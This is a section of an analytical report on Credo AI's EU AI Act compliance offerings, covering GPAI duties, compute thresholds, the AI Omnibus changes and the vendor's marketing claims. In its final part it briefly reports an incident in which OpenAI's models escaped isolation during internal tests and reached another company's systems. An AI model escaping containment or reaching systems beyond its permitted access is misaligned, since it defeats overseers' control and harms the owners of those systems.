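- give companies that build the model into their systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including technology to detect when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining
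- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers outside the EU need a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

Providers whose models exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) can contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to a post on LexBlog. The threshold counts all the operations in training, so "computing power", the term on Credo AI's page, is slightly wrong. A common rule of thumb is six operations per model parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take

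6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

and stay below the threshold. Twice as much text would put it above.

For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

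The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models. The Commission confirmed its approval on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). Providers that do not sign the Code have to show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The Commission could impose fines from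 August 2026.

### Who needed the GPAI pack

The Denver company did not train the language model inside its tool, but it may have fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on its own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning makes a company a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

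If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Training on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.01% of the original, which is far below the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise concludes that a company that lightly fine-tunes a model for its own branded chatbot remains only a system provider.

Compute is an imperfect measure of change, however. Technology's Legal Edge reports fine-tuning projects that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with fairly little data. Companies may also not know how much compute the original model took. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third of that amount, so the presumption will rarely matter, but a company that has clearly altered what a model can do should not rely on the compute threshold alone.

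It is hard to find a Credo AI customer that needed the pack. datenschutz notizen's *EU AI Act obligations for general purpose AI models take effect* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the model makers that signed the Code. Credo AI's market is mostly companies that adopt AI. Its examples in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* include a human resources start-up and a facial recognition provider, neither of which would normally make general-purpose models. Some large customers may train their own, but none is known to have needed the pack for that reason.

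It could still have been a useful guide to what a supplier must provide. The Denver company is entitled to the second item on the Article 53 list because it builds on the model, but the manufacturer in Stuttgart is not and would have to ask the Denver company for the information or require it in the contract.

### AI literacy, the AI Pact and standards work

In February 2025 far more of Credo AI's customers had to deal with AI literacy, as Article 4 began requiring providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, given their background and the system's context. Through its AI Governance Academy, Credo AI sold literacy training matched to people's jobs, an approach that fits Article 4 well: introductory modules for lawyers and managers, advanced modules for technical teams, and exercises for mixed groups.

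Rovilos and Gamboa wrote that "each relevant Policy Pack" also included a request for evidence of AI literacy. This could leave a gap for companies whose staff use only minimal-risk systems, because they still have the literacy duty but none of the five packs is obviously meant for them. The questionnaire may deal with this separately. The AI Omnibus has since softened Article 4, so companies now have to "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level.

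Rovilos and Gamboa also cited Credo AI's signature of the AI Pact, a voluntary programme for companies preparing for the Act. The European Commission lists it among more than 230 signatories, which pledge to adopt an AI governance strategy, map the systems likely to be high-risk and promote AI literacy among staff. These pledges closely match what Credo AI sells. They are not legally binding, and signing shows interest in the law but is little evidence of a product's quality. Other signatories include Mastercard, a Credo AI customer, and Saidot and Modulos, which also sell AI governance software.

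The post presents Credo AI's participation in the AI Office's first literacy workshop as evidence of "leadership", but attending a workshop is weak evidence of that. It also says that the company was "actively involved in international standardization efforts", without naming a committee, a standard or a contribution.

### The forecasts for 2025

Rovilos and Gamboa ended with a calendar that gave the right date for the GPAI duties and correctly added that models already on the market had until August 2027. They expected the Code of Practice by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that May was also the official target. Rovilos and Gamboa had warned that the Code might not be finished, in which case the Commission could set common rules itself. A model maker who followed their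 calendar would have expected three months between the final Code and the start of the duties, but had about three weeks.

Their forecast that CEN and CENELEC would publish harmonised standards in late 2025 was less accurate. By then the most advanced was prEN 18286, a draft on quality management, which CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes as the first to reach that stage. A draft gives no presumption of compliance. The Denver company would have reached the end of 2025 without a finished European standard for the quality management system that Credo AI had been offering to help it build since March 2024.

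## The delay to the high-risk rules and the company's response, September 2025 to December 2026

In autumn 2025 Credo AI's customers were preparing for 2 August 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. On 19 November the European Commission proposed postponing those duties. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied the new start date to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. The proposal followed "intense lobbying" for a delay, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

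Under the proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the governments removed the confirmation step and made those dates fixed. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

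Until then, August 2026 remained the legal deadline, and a company that stopped preparing in November 2025 was relying on a law that had not yet been adopted. A bank that bought compliance software in January to be ready by August acted reasonably, but it ended up with sixteen more months than it had planned for.

### Missing standards and late guidelines

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, explains in its preamble that standards, guidance and the national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

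The Act requires the Denver company's CV-screening tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A finished standard could specify how to test this and what result to record. Because the standards are late, a Policy Pack can only repeat the Act's wording or suggest a test chosen by Credo AI, and passing that test brings no presumption of compliance.

The lack of Commission guidance on which systems are high-risk was the more important gap for the questionnaire that sorts use cases by risk. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline for publishing that guidance. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

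Credo AI had been offering its questionnaire since at least February 2025, fifteen months before the draft. During that time, customers who answered that a system performed only a "narrow procedural task" relied on their own or their lawyers' reading of Article 6. The answer was clear enough for a tool that ranks applicants, but a customer whose tool set aside applications without a welding certificate had to guess how an authority would later read the law.

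The guidelines will not fully settle such cases. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises that a company whose classification contradicts them will need "a reasoned file behind it".

A company with 300 use cases should therefore keep the reason for each classification, the date and the version of the guidance it used, not just a yes or no. When the final text appears, it can then find the doubtful cases instead of repeating all 300 questionnaires. A product like Credo AI's registry could make this easy if customers record their reasons in it.

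### What the playbook claims

Credo AI responded to the new law with a free playbook, *The EU AI Omnibus, explained*. It offers a calendar of deadlines up to December 2030, six "judgments" to present to a board, and an action checklist. It also sets out separate duties for high-risk providers, deployers, GPAI model providers, importers and smaller firms. This is a clear improvement on the company's older list, which addressed everyone "building or using" AI.

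On the download page, Credo AI describes the AI Omnibus as "not a rollback" and says that "not a single core obligation changed". It does not define "core" there. Several obligations did change:

| Subject | Before | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Ensure a sufficient level among staff, as far as possible | Take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level |
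| Registering an Annex III system that the provider considers exempt | Include a summary of the reasons and the countries of sale | Neither item needed |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Simplified form for small and medium-sized firms | Also for small mid-caps |
| Quality management (Article 63) | Simplified procedure for the smallest firms | Also for small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
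| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly under the Act | Equivalent duties to follow under the machinery law |
| Helping a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one (Article 25) | Cooperate and supply information and access | Duty spelled out in more detail, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% |

For the Denver company, Credo AI's claim is nearly true. A CV-screening tool is still high-risk, and its provider's main duties haven't changed. If the company is small enough, it may simplify some of the paperwork, but it still has to fix a tool that rejects too many women.

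The claim is weakest for AI literacy, one of the few duties that most of Credo AI's customers already had in 2025. Legislators said the original obligation was too strict for some companies. A bank that had planned to test every employee's knowledge can now choose a lighter programme, though it still has to take some steps.

Complying with the registration change costs providers little. A provider that claims an exemption must still register, and an authority can still ask for its full assessment. But the public, including a rejected applicant who looks up the system, can no longer read a summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk.

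Machinery is the largest exception. The Stuttgart manufacturer that buys the CV tool may also build AI into its machines, such as a camera system that stops a press when a hand comes too close. Under the original Act, such a system could be high-risk and directly subject to the Act's duties. Now the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These are meant to give the same level of protection, so the duties should reappear there, but the manufacturer cannot yet read them.

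The AI Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component for other regulated products. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A questionnaire that still treats every AI component in a regulated product as a safety component would now misclassify some systems.

Modulos, a competitor of Credo AI, describes the changes more precisely than the claim that "not a single core obligation changed". It acknowledges that the high-risk category has shrunk, "though by less than the headlines imply", and notes that every stand-alone Annex III category is unchanged.

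### The dates

Article 113 now gives fixed dates, so Credo AI is right that the adopted law does not contain the "conditional delay" discussed in many articles. Modulos confirms this and attributes the confusion to the November proposal, which contained a condition.

Fixed dates make planning easier, but they leave providers with the risk that the standards will be late, because the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. The legislators wrote only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are ready in time. Some help will come late in any case. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, three months before the Denver company needs such a plan.

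Credo AI also correctly states that transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the same date for enforcement against model providers. Credo AI's short summary leaves out an exception to the transparency rules. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial if the systems were on the market before 2 August. The exception did not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

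The power to fine applies to companies that make models, so it adds little direct risk for an insurer that uses one. The AI Omnibus, however, extended the role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises those models. The Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as bank systems and AI in regulated products. It can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Denver company built its tool on another firm's model, so it normally remains under national supervision.

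Regulators were at least preparing to use their powers by the autumn. According to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate with the Commission, discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on 17 September. Brinsa, a consultant, compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator "already running a caseload". The agenda is weak evidence for that, since authorities also set priorities before they have any cases.

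The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Credo AI counts two prohibitions, as the law's text does, while the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, combines them into one. Credo AI also correctly gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

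A general image generator can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended it to make the prohibited material. This happens if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce that material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that uses the generator breaks the rule only if it does so to make such images, so an advertising agency that uses one for product pictures does not break it.

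Credo AI promotes the calendar on its page as including "the 2026 obligations most enterprises are missing right now", but gives no evidence for "most". Companies that ran customer chatbots or published deepfakes did have obligations to check in August 2026. Many banks and insurers, though, mainly had to confirm that they had no such systems, and the large workload moved to 2027.

### The advice from lawyers, rivals and a critic

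Others who advise companies largely agreed with Credo AI. The law firm Steptoe also describes the Act's core requirements as intact, and Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* finds that the omnibus does not materially affect the Act's fundamental requirements. The DPO Centre, which sells data protection services, recommended using the extra time to map AI systems and document their classification. OneTrust, a rival vendor, had said the original proposal was "not about weakening the AI Act".

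All of them earn money when companies prepare, so agreement among so many of them is weaker evidence than it appears. The advice to make an inventory early is still sound, because a company cannot estimate the cost of compliance until it knows which of its systems are high-risk, and a provider may need a year or more to redesign and test such a system. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* also suggests running the work on transparency and on high-risk systems as separate projects with separate deadlines.

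The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who has no software to sell, reaches a similar conclusion about the content of the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that they are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has mainly given itself more time. She regards this continuity as a failure because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Credo AI presents it as a reason to keep preparing. If Raposo's criticism gains support, lawmakers could amend the duties again before December 2027, and some early work would be wasted.

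The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also gives some vendors a reason to wait. The AI Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model until the design changes significantly, so one early sale also exempts later ones. The Denver company could sell its tool to Stuttgart in 2026 and keep selling the unchanged version to new customers in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

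In practice, it probably could not do so for long. Software vendors revise their products often, and replacing the language model inside the tool could well count as a significant change. Large customers may also ask for the Act's documentation in their contracts. Still, a vendor with a stable product should compare the cost of preparing now with the cost of leaving the design unchanged, and advice to start early omits that comparison.

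### Automatic updates and outdated pages

The 2026 changes were a good test of a feature Credo AI advertises. On a product page from August 2026, which may have been a trial version, the company promises "auto-updated policy packs" and a database of more than 160 policies that "keeps pace with global regulation".

The company's web page about the Act still carried the outdated promise of Policy Packs in September 2025, and its regulatory expertise page still listed the old 6% maximum fine in July 2026. A marketing department may maintain these pages separately from the product, so the errors are not evidence that the Policy Packs were out of date.

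A customer can check whether the updates are working for the Act by looking at the packs. After July 2026, the pack for high-risk providers should give December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to a hiring tool. The evidence request for AI literacy should reflect the softer duty, and the intake questionnaire should ask about the new prohibitions and use the narrower definition of a safety component.

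The August page also makes a bolder promise, that "every system stays provably compliant". No update can make a hiring tool compliant if its accuracy or bias is unacceptable. The page also advertises a 60% reduction in manual governance workload. An unnamed executive at a large financial company is quoted giving the same figure, but for "governance friction", which is not the same thing. The page gives no method for measuring either reduction.

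### Analysts and customers

Credo AI's best-known outside endorsement is from Forrester, a research firm that compares business software, which named it a "Leader" in its ranking of AI governance products for the third quarter of 2025. Credo AI says it received the highest possible score in 12 criteria, including AI policy management and innovation. This is reasonable evidence that the product compares well with its competitors, but a high score for managing policies does not show that a pack describes Article 9 correctly or that a customer who completes it would satisfy an authority.

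Gartner, another research firm, mentioned Credo AI in its 2025 market guide for AI governance platforms, which means only that Gartner considered the company a relevant supplier. Credo AI also advertises that the business magazine *Fast Company* ranked it sixth in the applied AI category of its 2026 list of innovative companies, but this ranking has little bearing on legal compliance.

The customer cases in the OECD's *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, a catalogue entry, are more concrete. All three date from June 2024:

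- A global reinsurer used the platform to produce standardised reports on algorithmic bias, for new regulations and for customers who asked.
- A human resources start-up used a Policy Pack for New York City's hiring law, which requires a bias audit before an employer uses such software.
- A facial recognition provider used the platform to report on the fairness and performance of its service.

The OECD does not vet the entries, and none of the three is about the EU AI Act, which had not yet come into force. The work they describe would still be useful under the Act. For example, a bias report on a hiring tool could help meet the data requirements in Article 10. But the New York law concerns bias audits and notices, and the Act requires much more than these from the provider of the same tool.

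### From the deadline to AI agents

By autumn 2026 Credo AI was promoting both its Omnibus playbook and the governance of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On 22 September it announced support for AIUC-1, a standard for agents. It opened the announcement with a recent security incident in which OpenAI's models escaped isolation during internal tests and reached another company's systems. *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, the page for its October conference in New York, presents governance as "the only path to trusting" agentic AI.

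This gives the company a way to sell governance software without relying on an EU deadline. It also addresses a real problem, because an agent can change what it does after an employee has filled in the intake form. The AI Omnibus created no separate duties for agents, so the Act still classifies them mainly by use. An agent that screens job applicants will be high-risk from December 2027, and passing an AIUC-1 audit will not replace its conformity assessment.
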